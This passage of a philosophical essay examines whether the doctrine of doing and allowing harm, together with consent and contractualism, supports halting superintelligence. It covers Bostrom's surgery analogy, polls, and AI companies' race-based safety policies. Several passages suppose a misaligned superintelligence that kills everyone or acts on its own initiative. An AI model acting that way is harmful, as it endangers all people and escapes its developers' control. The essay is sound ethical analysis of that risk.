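Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, accepts that the driver will do harm but denies that this gives her much reason to stay at home. Suppose a rock is lying on the rail of a motorway bridge and is likely to fall on a car. Ann replaces it with an identical rock, which is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If it kills someone, Ann will have done harm. Yet she hasn't made anyone's prospects worse, as she would have by putting a rock on an empty rail.

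Unruh thinks everyday acts resemble replacing the rock. For any person living 200 years from now, a trip to the supermarket today is as likely to prevent her early death as to cause it. Unruh compares the shopper to an official who distributes vaccines from one of two storage units. Both contain the same proportion of contaminated vials, but the second is slightly more convenient. Using the second will make different people ill, but it doesn't raise anyone's risk, and it seems permissible.

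MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated a similar reply and answered it with a case from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an automatic system that stops it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save more patients on board. Everyone in the town is safer overall with this ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong. So an act isn't permissible just because it leaves nobody worse off in expectation.

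Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each particular harm rather than to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance makes people more likely to die by being run over by it and less likely to die from lack of treatment, and the second change does not cancel the first. A trip to the supermarket doesn't raise anyone's chance of suffering any particular distant harm. This answer depends on how finely we divide harms into kinds. If we counted both ways of dying simply as early death, driving the ambulance would seem as innocent as going to the supermarket.

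### Other ways out

The third premise is open to question because staying still can also be a way of doing harm. In a case from Bennett, an earthquake knocks you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay there, you kill her. Bennett's theory implies that a person makes something happen if it depends on her keeping still when she could have moved in countless other ways. If a driver decided to spend her life motionless, a particular history of the world would follow, so perhaps she would be doing all the harm in it. If every option involves doing harm, the doctrine gives her no reason to prefer staying at home.

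MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on her keeping still even if no single event in it does. They admit they are not completely confident that their argument favours immobility, but they think that if it doesn't, it favours some equally unattractive way of life, such as never planning anything.

On Tenenbaum's view, a deontologist can also reject the sixth premise by refusing to multiply constraints by probabilities. She would then need another explanation of why rolling the dice is wrong. She might say that rolling them, unlike buying milk, is deliberately gambling with a life for a dollar.

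MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest that deontologists should devote their lives to improving the long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The expected benefits would then be large enough to compare with the unforeseen harms. Unruh considers this far too demanding and, if her reply works, unnecessary. The suggestion would also do little to settle the dispute about AI, because people who want to halt superintelligence and people who want to build it both say they are trying to prevent human extinction.

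### Whether a foreseeable AI catastrophe is different

Anyone who uses the doctrine against AI developers needs a reply to the paralysis argument, because otherwise the doctrine would also prohibit a trip to the supermarket. Unruh's reply is useful because it doesn't excuse the developers too. Nobody can say how buying milk might kill someone in 200 years, or why staying at home would be safer. But people can describe how a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, and it could not do so if nobody built it. If building it adds a 10% chance of death, everyone alive has worse prospects in at least that respect.

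Unruh's focus on particular harms also limits how developers may offset the danger. She describes a factory owner who releases more toxic waste into a river while filtering out the same amount. The residents' risk of poisoning stays the same, so the constraint doesn't apply. Cleaning up the local air instead would compensate the residents by reducing a different danger, but the constraint would still count against polluting the river. On this view, a developer may cancel out a risk of AI takeover by removing an equal risk of AI takeover for the same people. Curing cancer or preventing pandemics would not cancel out the risk, though a supporter of the middle position could still say that a large enough benefit outweighs it.

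A company that expects its rivals to build an equally dangerous system can argue that people would face the same danger without it. Unruh accepts that harm is easier to justify when the victim would have been no better off otherwise. But she also considers an agent who shoots someone whom another gunman would otherwise have shot, and agrees that he clearly should not shoot. She suggests that we feel this partly because we can never rule out that the victim would have escaped the other gunman. There is more doubt of this kind in an AI race, because rivals may fail, governments may step in, and a company that stays in the race may make the others go faster.

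### When nobody can give a probability

A regulator who cannot tell whether the danger is 0.1% or 30% cannot apply a threshold of 2%. Giving extra weight to harm does not solve this problem. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is between 1% and 50%, and the chance of a war or pandemic that only superintelligence could prevent is in the same range. With a harm weight of 10, if the AI risk is 1%, developers may build when the chance of such a war or pandemic is above about 9%. If the AI risk is 50%, that chance would have to be above 91%, which is outside the range. The estimates are therefore too wide to settle whether developers may build.

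One response is to use a standard based on knowledge instead of probability. Tarsney reports a proposal by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs that a person may take a morally risky option only if she knows that it won't violate a constraint. In the everyday sense, a careful driver knows that she won't kill anyone on the way to the shops. On Häggström's account, the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb did not know that they wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Isaacs's standard fits Häggström's demand that AI developers, not their critics, provide the evidence. But people disagree about how much doubt is compatible with knowledge. Many would hesitate to say that they know a lottery ticket will lose, even when its chance of winning is far smaller than a driver's chance of a fatal accident.

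The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for dangers of this kind, under which regulators should guard against the worst outcomes even when they cannot say how likely those outcomes are. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the least costly way to reduce a danger, so the principle doesn't automatically require a halt to AI development if safety rules would reduce the danger as much.

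Comparing worst outcomes cannot settle the choice either, since halting AI development could also end in extinction. A supporter of the asymmetry can say that the doctrine of doing and allowing should then decide, just as it rules out rolling the enchanted dice. In the dice case, though, there was no more reason to expect a rescue than a killing. The lack of reliable probabilities for AI does not make the two dangers equally likely, and even rough evidence that one was far greater would be a reason not to treat them as a tie.

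## Whether consent or shared benefit removes the objection

The man trapped on the road in Foot's story gains nothing when the jeep drives over him. The people AI developers put at risk might gain a great deal, since the system that could kill them might instead cure their diseases. If the possible victims and the possible beneficiaries are the same 8 billion people, building superintelligence may be more like a dangerous operation, which surgeons are permitted to perform even though some patients die, than like killing one person to save five.

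### Risky surgery

Bostrom offers surgery as a better comparison than Russian roulette. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone is in roughly her position, because without superintelligence we will all die within a few decades.

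A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation has done harm, so anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing has to explain why surgeons may operate. Part of the explanation is that the odds are good, and part is that the patient has agreed. A surgeon who drugged a heart patient and gave her a bypass against her will would be committing a serious assault, even if she recovered. Quinn's account predicts that consent matters, since a person with authority over her own body can let someone cut it open or refuse.

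Doctors operate on people who arrive unconscious because they presume the patient would agree. Most people would, and nobody can ask the patient in time. The presumption lapses if she wakes up or a nurse finds a refusal she has signed. Nearly all the adults whom AI would put at risk are conscious, so developers cannot claim to be in the position of an emergency doctor. Infants cannot be asked, but a surgeon normally has to ask the parents before operating on a baby.

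According to Bostrom, whether a patient should have the operation depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she cares about years in the distant future, whether a more skilful surgeon might soon become available, and how much better she would feel afterwards. He intends the same considerations to apply to superintelligence. But medical knowledge alone can't tell a surgeon how a patient feels about risk or the distant future, and these attitudes make a large difference. For instance, discounting future years at 3% more than halves the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model. Two patients with the same heart condition could reasonably make opposite choices, which is one reason to let each of them choose.

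Each patient can decide whether to have a bypass, because operating on one patient does not endanger another, and a patient who refuses avoids the operation's risks. Nobody can opt out of the risk from launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone, so the comparison with surgery fails because the launch lacks the consent that makes surgery permissible.

### Shiffrin's gold cubes

Consent can matter even if everybody is going to be better off, though a developer might call it a formality in that case. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) gives an example in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*. A rich man, whom she calls Wealthy, wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He cannot land there or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He takes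 care to avoid hitting anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man, called Unlucky, keeps the gold and admits that he is better off on the whole. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has still wronged him.

A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of mortal danger has done nothing wrong, although the injury is the same as Unlucky's and neither man agreed to it. Shiffrin's explanation is that the rescuer inflicted a harm to prevent a greater one, whereas Wealthy inflicted a harm to confer what she calls a pure benefit, a good that doesn't consist in removing or preventing any harm. When a person cannot be asked, preventing a greater harm to him can justify harming him, but making him richer usually can't. Similarly, a surgeon may set an unconscious patient's leg but may not open her skull to give her a superb memory.

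Shiffrin was writing about procreation, where parents expose a child to the harms of life to give it life's benefits. Her test also applies to the benefits Bostrom hopes for. Curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease would prevent harm, and so would stopping a war or an engineered pandemic. New levels of flourishing would be pure benefits, at least for people whose lives are already going well. Bostrom supposes that life after superintelligence might be twice as good. On Shiffrin's view, that prospect does little to justify a risk of death for anyone who has not accepted the risk, however much it adds to the expected outcome.

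Most of the extra years in Bostrom's model come from defeating ageing, and these are harder to classify as benefits or as prevented harms. Shiffrin thinks a person suffers harm when her life departs sharply from what she wills, as it does when she is in pain or disabled, whether or not she is worse off than before. She suggests that death is a harm for similar reasons. If so, dying harms an 85-year-old who badly wants to go on living, even though people have always died at about that age. Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that life is worth having up to about seventy and that further years add little. On that view, five hundred healthy years would hardly count as a benefit, let alone as the prevention of a harm.

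Bostrom rejects the full cup. He suspects that people find it plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers systematically underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their remaining years, but the surrogates' error is just as relevant to consent. A developer who presumes the consent of 8 billion strangers knows much less about their wishes than the surrogates knew about the patients'.

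Shiffrin's test therefore supports part of Bostrom's case, but only for people who cannot be asked. Wealthy could not talk to the islanders. His conduct would have been worse if he could have telephoned them and chose not to. AI companies are closer to that situation, because they can easily reach much of the world.

### Frick's vaccines

If 8 billion people cannot each give consent, developers might still try to justify the risk to each person individually. Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, requires this kind of justification. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must come from individuals, so a million people's complaints about headaches do not add up to outweigh one person's death.

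Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that a risk must be justified to people by their prospects beforehand (ex ante), rather than by what eventually happens to them (ex post). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and three vaccines, of which we can make only one:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus will leave each of them with a limp for life.
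- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying of the virus. About 1,000 children will almost certainly die, but nobody can say which.
- Vaccine 3 also leaves 999,000 children unharmed, but it is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify.

Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 2 ex post, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Ex ante, Vaccine 2 is better. If there were only one child, Clara, her carers could choose Vaccine 2 for her sake, since a 0.1% chance of death is a risk worth taking to avoid a certain disability. Frick treats the mass vaccination as a million such choices. He does not extend this reasoning to Vaccine 3. Just as many children die under it, but the 1,000 doomed children never had a chance, so nobody can tell them that the choice was a good bet for them.

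The philosopher Korbinian Rüger thinks Frick's argument for giving identified people priority over unidentified ones is unsound, and he recommends that contractualists adopt an amended ex post approach instead. This disagreement matters less for AI than for vaccines. In Vaccine 2, the survivors walk normally because the authorities accepted the deaths of other children. Nobody would benefit in this way from a superintelligence that either killed everyone or succeeded and killed no one. So a launch may be easier to justify than Vaccine 2, provided that each person's prospects are good enough.

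But in Frick's cases the virus kills the children. If a child dies after receiving Vaccine 2, the vaccine has failed to protect her, so the doctors have allowed her death rather than caused it. A vaccine whose side effects killed 1,000 healthy children would be a closer parallel to superintelligence, and it would be harder to justify under the doctrine.

Frick also restricts his own principle. Suppose a government wants to choose people by lottery for fatal medical experiments that would lengthen everyone else's life. Before the draw, the scheme improves each citizen's prospects. But carrying it out requires a doctor to kill a particular person whose prospects are by then terrible. Frick requires the agents to be able to justify each stage to each person at the time, which rules the experiments out. Launching an AI system might meet this requirement, because once the system is running the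 developers don't have to do anything further to a particular person. But Kamm's ambulance, which is designed not to brake for a pedestrian, would seem to meet it too. If it is wrong to buy that ambulance, improving everyone's prospects is not enough to justify a launch.

### The young and the old

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that Frick can divide his vaccination cases into individual gambles because every child faces the same risk, whereas many other social risks are uneven. Superintelligence resembles the vaccination cases in that everyone would face the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, but people would gain very different amounts from success.

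Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He doesn't calculate a break-even risk for each group, but his formula can be used to do so. A healthy 20-year-old may have 60 years left. If a successful launch would raise that to 1,400, launching increases her life expectancy at any extinction risk below 96%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 20/80, or 25%. For an 80-year-old with 8 years left, the limits are 99% and 71%. So if a successful launch would add 20 years and the extinction risk were 50%, a developer could justify launching to the 80-year-old by the effect on his own life expectancy, but couldn't justify it to the 20-year-old that way.

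The full cup would reverse these positions. Suppose that years after seventy count for nothing, and that the 20-year-old can already expect 46 of the 50 years before then. If a successful launch would guarantee her all 50, she should refuse any risk above 8%. The 80-year-old would neither gain nor lose from the launch.

Comparing a launch with never having superintelligence also makes the test too easy to pass, because people might do even better by waiting. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% today and safety research will reduce it by a tenth each year, to about 7% in ten years. A 20-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying during that time, and an 80-year-old about a 60% chance. The table shows how likely each is to live through a successful launch.

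| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 80% | 92% |
| 80-year-old | 80% | 37% |

The younger and the older person each have a complaint against the launch date that suits the other. The younger person loses 12 percentage points if the launch happens now, and the older one loses 43 if it waits. A contractualist who minimises the strongest complaint would launch now, for the sake of the old, even if the young vastly outnumber them. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion through prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He argues that people who are about to die are badly off in an important way, so giving them priority brings the best launch date forward.

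The doctrine of doing and allowing changes this comparison. Waiting allows the older person to die of natural causes, while launching now may kill both of them. If a death from AI counts twice as much as a death from illness, the two complaints are about equally strong, and at any higher weight the younger person's is stronger. So the doctrine still matters in a theory that looks only at each person's prospects, because even a small harm weight can decide whose complaint prevails.

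Some people may have no prospect of benefit. Bostrom argues that poor people have more to gain from an early launch, partly because they have fewer years left on average. He sets aside who will actually receive the benefits, but notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might get more of them. A woman who could never obtain the new medicine would share the danger without any benefit, so her own prospects would be like those of Foot's man on the road.

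### A veto for everyone

Häggström has proposed two ways of asking humanity for its consent. His 2025 paper starts from the idea that it is immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without Häggström's informed consent. This idea faces a problem raised by Hansson, who thinks that risks should be part of a fair system that benefits each person. In *Informed consent out of context* (2006), Hansson criticised attempts to apply the medical notion of consent to engineering projects. If everyone affected by a new dam or railway had a veto, hardly anything would get built. But Hansson argued that a procedure without a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

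Hansson had other reasons for doubting that consent could work outside medicine. Planners often can't identify exactly whom a project will affect, but this isn't a problem with a risk of human extinction, which affects everyone. He also complained that asking for consent limits the public to accepting or rejecting a plan that somebody else has drawn up, and this does apply to AI. A referendum on whether to launch a finished system would come after the companies had decided what to build, how quickly and with what precautions, and refusing might be much harder by then.

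Häggström accepts that the medical notion of consent does not suit projects of this size. He still thinks AI companies need the population's democratic consent, even if they were certain to avoid an existential catastrophe, because success would transform every part of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and says we currently have neither.

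In *Full speed ahead*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström raises the requirement to a solid majority of the world's population. He still thinks requiring unanimity would amount to a blanket prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much". He also says his earlier paper insisted on informed consent, but that paper concluded that informed consent fits such projects badly and replaced it with democratic consent.

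Häggström says there that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, and infers a "shockingly elitist mindset". He is right about the omission. Bostrom comes closest to the subject in discussing conflicts of interest between groups, and in a footnote on why people's stated preferences may not match their interests. People may be mistaken about the dangers, care about their grandchildren, misunderstand what is good for them, or say what they think sounds respectable. All of this treats a person's answer as evidence about what would benefit her, whereas a surgeon asking for consent treats the patient's answer as a decision.

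The inference about Bostrom's mindset is weaker. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and someone can work out what would be good for people without claiming a right to impose it on them. But he chose the comparison with surgery and used it to reject the comparison with Russian roulette, so a reader who accepts the surgery comparison can fairly ask whether the patient has agreed.

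### Whether a majority can consent for a minority

If the five people drowning in Foot's story and the man on the road voted on whether to drive over him, and he lost five to one, he would have taken part in a fair procedure, but driving over him would still seem wrong. On Quinn's view, this is because his body would hardly be his own if other people could dispose of it by outvoting him.

Yet majorities often impose deadly risks on minorities. Parliaments set speed limits, license power stations and send conscripts to war, and few people think each decision needs the agreement of everyone it might kill. A defender of the strict position could answer that most of these risks are small, or that they come from arrangements that also benefit the objectors. Conscription is harder to justify this way, and many people object to it for that reason.

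A vote gives a government authority to act, but it does not remove a person's objection to what somebody does to her, as her own consent would. A woman who votes against a launch has not consented to it, though she may have less to complain about than if a few executives had decided, since she had the same say as everybody else. A vote would thus answer Häggström's complaint about Altman, but the launch would still differ from surgery, where the patient consents to the risk.

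On the middle position, partial consent could still raise the limit on permitted risk. Suppose harm normally has a weight of 10, and people have an average of 40 years left to live, to which superintelligence would add 20. The highest permitted risk is then about 4.8%. If 70% of people freely accept the risk, harm to them needs no extra weight, so the average weight falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, and the limit rises to about 12%. A 10% risk would become permissible because most people had agreed to it. Someone who holds the strict position would object that the other 30%, about 2.5 billion people, are no better protected than before.

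A majority that voted for a halt would also overrule a minority, including heart patients who would gladly accept the risk. In medical consent, a patient's refusal is enough to stop an operation, but her wish to have one doesn't oblige anyone to perform it. This gives some support to the asymmetry, although a patient who cannot find a willing surgeon is in a different position from one whose willing surgeon is barred from operating.

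### What people tell pollsters

Häggström guesses that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse would be worth accepting to live to 1,000, would think the question crazy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Neither claim comes from a survey. The claim about drugs also needs qualifying, because dying people do accept treatments that might kill them, as Bostrom points out. And a 10% crash rate for a plane would be a measured frequency, whereas Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who accepted or refused a "10%" risk in a survey might therefore not have the same thing in mind as the researchers who wrote the question.

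Several recent polls measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they find acceptable. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and still left AI off their list. Despite the title, this doesn't show that they don't care, and it certainly doesn't show that they consent to the risk. A voter may worry more about next month's rent, or think that no politician can do anything about AI.

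*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much more worried group. Its respondents attended a talk and a two-sided discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went ahead unimpeded. After the event, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of humanity, though these respondents had at least heard some of the arguments.

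The general public's knowledge is harder to measure. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. This test is demanding, since someone who knows all about AI risk might still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, but it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. Passing it would not make someone an informed voter in Häggström's sense, because a person can name AI as a danger without knowing how large the danger might be or what she might gain by accepting it.

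The wording of a poll question about a halt matters a great deal. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a pause. This wording gave people both an authority and a reason to say yes, and YouGov went on to test three versions of the question. It also found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. This gap is in the direction Bostrom's account of the two groups' interests implies, but the question covered extinction from any cause, and young people may worry more in general.

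The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI given proof of safety, and it is easy to agree to "proven safe" as a condition when nobody has said what would count as proof. Häggström wants the consent of a majority of the world's population, which a poll of Americans cannot establish.

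A poll could not supply the missing consent, even if 90% of respondents favoured a launch. Answering a hypothetical question is not the same as agreeing to let someone risk your life, and those in favour cannot consent for the other 10%. Polls are better at showing that consent is absent. A doctor may presume that an unconscious patient would want an operation only if there is no good evidence that she would refuse. A developer who presumes the public's agreement must likewise account for evidence that many people say no when asked.

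## Whether developers and governments do harm or only allow it

The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm favours a halt only if people who build superintelligence do harm and people who stop building it merely allow harm. A single company that stops building fits this description well. The description fits less well when the company's rivals would build anyway, and it may not fit at all when a government stops companies that want to continue.

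### Companies that stop

A company that never starts work on superintelligence clearly only allows the deaths from cancer and heart disease that superintelligence might have prevented. If it stops halfway, a patient might complain that it has taken away help that was on its way. Philosophers study this complaint through cases about safety nets. In one by Jeff McMahan, which Woollard retells in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put down. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to kill him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, the firefighter seems only to let him die.

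McMahan's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that someone who removes protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or hasn't started to work. Otherwise he does harm. The firefighter merely allows harm because he put the net down himself and it had not yet caught anyone, whereas the enemy does harm because he hadn't provided it.

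By this test, a company only allows harm if it abandons a half-built system, or if it switches off a medical system that already keeps patients alive but needs the company's staff and computers to run. If hospitals run a downloaded copy on their own machines and the company disables it remotely, the company does harm, because the protection was working and needed nothing more from the company. The doctrine of doing and allowing therefore supports a voluntary pause on new systems more clearly than the recall of old ones.

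A company may also discover that a system it has already released is dangerous. The encyclopedia describes a poisoner who put a lethal dose in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she keeps quiet, she allows her earlier act to become a killing. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the poison. So her duty to stop her own poison from killing seems stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill. Unruh explains this by the special obligations people have towards those they have wronged. If that is right, a company must protect the people its system has endangered before it helps others, and can't justify leaving the system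 running because its engineers are busy helping patients.

### Companies that build because rivals would

An AI developer may say that if it stopped, a rival would build the same thing with less care. Companies have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase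 the overall risk of severe harm.

If the presence of a rival meant that a company was only allowing harm, the doctrine would give it little reason to stop. Some definitions of doing harm have this implication because they depend on whether the harm would have happened without the agent. A drowning swimmer would have died even if no bystander had been there, so a bystander who ignores him allows his death. A man held under water would have lived without his attacker, so the attacker kills him. By the same test, a company that destroys the world a day before its rival would have done so appears only to have allowed the destruction.

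Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample to the test. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, but he plainly killed the prisoner. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

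Woollard traces the error to an assumption that someone does harm only if their action makes the difference to whether the harm happens. In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Woollard gives Baxter a bulletproof shield, so Sassan cannot save Victor. Sassan still kills Victor if he shoots, whereas Baxter is the killer if Sassan does not. Similarly, the plans of a company's rivals in an AI race affect whether people will die, but if the company's own system kills them, the company has done the harm.

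This settles who does the harm, but not whether the company may take the risk. Nobody gains when Franz takes Hans's place, whereas a careful company claims that people are safer if it competes to develop AI. Suppose Franz had taken the job to smuggle prisoners out, and had saved more than he tortured. A supporter of the strict position would still condemn him, someone who cared only about outcomes would not, and a threshold deontologist's verdict would depend on how many he saved.

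People who agree that AI might kill everyone have argued about Anthropic along these lines. Its critics say that a rule against building a machine that could destroy humanity is as natural as the rule against murder, and has no exception for builders who think they are more careful than others. In their analogy, if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not join in with a method slightly less likely to succeed. The critics also object that treating superintelligence as inevitable excuses everyone who brings it closer, when governments could still ban the largest training runs.

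Anthropic's defenders answer that one company cannot eliminate the danger by stopping, and that a leading company can do safety research on the most advanced systems and argue for regulation with more authority. They compare it to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its enemies have them, even though every arsenal adds to the danger of an accident. They judge the company by whether it makes extinction less likely overall. Some critics would judge a company less harshly if it told the public that its whole industry was dangerous and campaigned for a law to shut the industry down, which would at least give people a chance to refuse the risk.

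### How much safer a careful company would have to make the race

On the middle position, part of the defence can be accepted, but a fall in the total risk is not enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals have a 20% chance of killing everyone if the careful company stays out. If it joins, its influence cuts the rivals' risk to 10%, but its own system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The total falls to 15%, so on the outcome-based position the company should join.

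To apply a harm weight k, we must separate the people the company would kill from the people it would save. If the company's failure is independent of what its rivals would have done, then in a fifth of the cases where its system kills everyone, a rival would have done so anyway. The company therefore has a 4% chance of killing people who would otherwise have lived and a 9% chance of saving people whom a rival would have killed. Joining is permissible only if 9 is greater than 4k, so any harm weight above 2.25 rules it out. If the company could cut its own risk to 0.5%, the two chances would be 0.4% and 9.9%, and it could join even with a harm weight of 20.

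The argument from rivals can succeed on the middle position, but only for a company whose system is far safer than the ones it displaces. The company also has to be right about how it will affect its rivals. A new competitor might make the others hurry, in which case the 10% could just as easily be 25%. And each company in a race can make this calculation on the assumption that it is the careful one, though they cannot all be safer than one another.

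Under OpenAI's condition, an adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That total already includes the risk from a rival's recklessness, and the condition applies regardless of whose system would do the killing. Anthropic's condition about its lead is even looser, because being behind a competitor does not by itself show that continuing would make anyone safer.

An existing danger also does not excuse adding to it. Unruh imagines a pedestrian whom a car might hit because the road is slippery. A driver who speeds up as he approaches her acts wrongly, although she was already at risk. If several companies each lowered their standards because the previous one had, every one could say that people were in danger before it acted.

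### Offsetting the danger

A company might also try to make up for the danger it creates by reducing danger elsewhere. Unruh contrasts the factory owner who filters the river with Clara, who has an app that tracks every risk her behaviour creates. When she drives home after drinking or goes to puncture her ex-boyfriend's tyres, she presses a "Make Up for It" button. The app then adjusts her other actions, for example by getting her to buy more fair-trade products or give more to charity, until the overall risk that she will harm somebody returns to its previous level.

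Unruh thinks Clara has something to apologise for, because the pedestrian on her route home is in more danger than before and gets nothing from her shopping. Clara would have nothing to apologise for if her only duty were to keep down the total harm she does.

AI companies seem better placed than Clara because everyone faces the same danger from all of them. If a company releases a risky new model and withdraws an equally risky old one, nobody has to end up worse off. But Unruh is discussing people who reduce risks they impose themselves. She doubts that preventing someone else from increasing a risk satisfies the constraint, and gives the example of a passenger who pays for trees to offset a flight.

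Anthropic's research might make Google's systems safer, and its lobbying might bring in a law that restrains OpenAI. On Unruh's view, both would count as aid, which might help to justify the danger from Anthropic's own systems on the middle position but would not cancel it. The worked example therefore treats the 9% chance of saving people from rivals as aid, without the extra weight given to the 4% chance of killing them.

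### Harm that comes through users or the AI itself

In the cases so far, the companies' own AI systems do the killing. A terrorist might instead use an AI system to design a virus, and then he is the obvious person to blame. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein gives the example of someone who accidentally trips a stranger at an airport. The stranger misses her flight, and a murderer kills her while she waits for another. She would have lived if she hadn't been tripped, but the person who tripped her did not kill her, because the murderer could have chosen otherwise and his choice came between the stumble and her death.

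An earlier contributor can still share the blame by encouraging the killer or deliberately giving him the means. Hosein gives the example of the Sudanese government, which armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur. A company that sells a general-purpose AI system falls between the Sudanese government and the clumsy traveller, because it supplies the means on purpose, but to millions of people who mostly want help with ordinary tasks. If it knows that the system can guide an amateur through making a virus and sells it anyway, its position is closer to that of the Sudanese government. The doctrine therefore gives a company a stronger reason to pause over possible accidents with its own systems than over possible misuse by its customers. This distinction matters less to a government deciding on a ban, since it has a duty to protect people from both.

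When an AI kills on its own initiative, it is harder to say who does harm and who only allows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that even a machine with no experiences can violate a person's moral status, just as a human being can. This argument concerns what happens to the victim and leaves open who is responsible. Woollard has argued that how the doctrine of doing and allowing applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society has yet to establish.

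Quinn's 1989 version of the doctrine helps here because it holds that a person can do harm through the action of an object. In his example, you are on a train heading towards some drowning people whom you want to save, and someone is tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, even though you stayed still. If you had failed to stop the train for some unrelated reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die. A company that keeps a dangerous AI running because it earns money resembles the passenger who wants the train to keep going.

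Even if a superintelligence had a will of its own, like the murderer at the airport, the company would have created it, whereas the traveller did not create the murderer. Parents are a closer comparison. Nobody calls them killers when their grown-up son commits a murder, but they had no reason to think there was a 10% chance that he would kill everyone. If they had such a reason and had him anyway, hoping he would become a great doctor, few of us would say that his free choice cleared them of blame.

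### Governments that block a rescue

A government that bans superintelligence stops people who want to help patients, for profit or otherwise, which goes beyond declining to help them itself. Suppose a man holds back a lifeguard while a child drowns. Most people would judge him much more like someone who had pushed the child under than like a sunbather who did nothing. McMahan's account explains this judgment: the man didn't provide the help he is cutting off, so he cannot claim to be withdrawing it.

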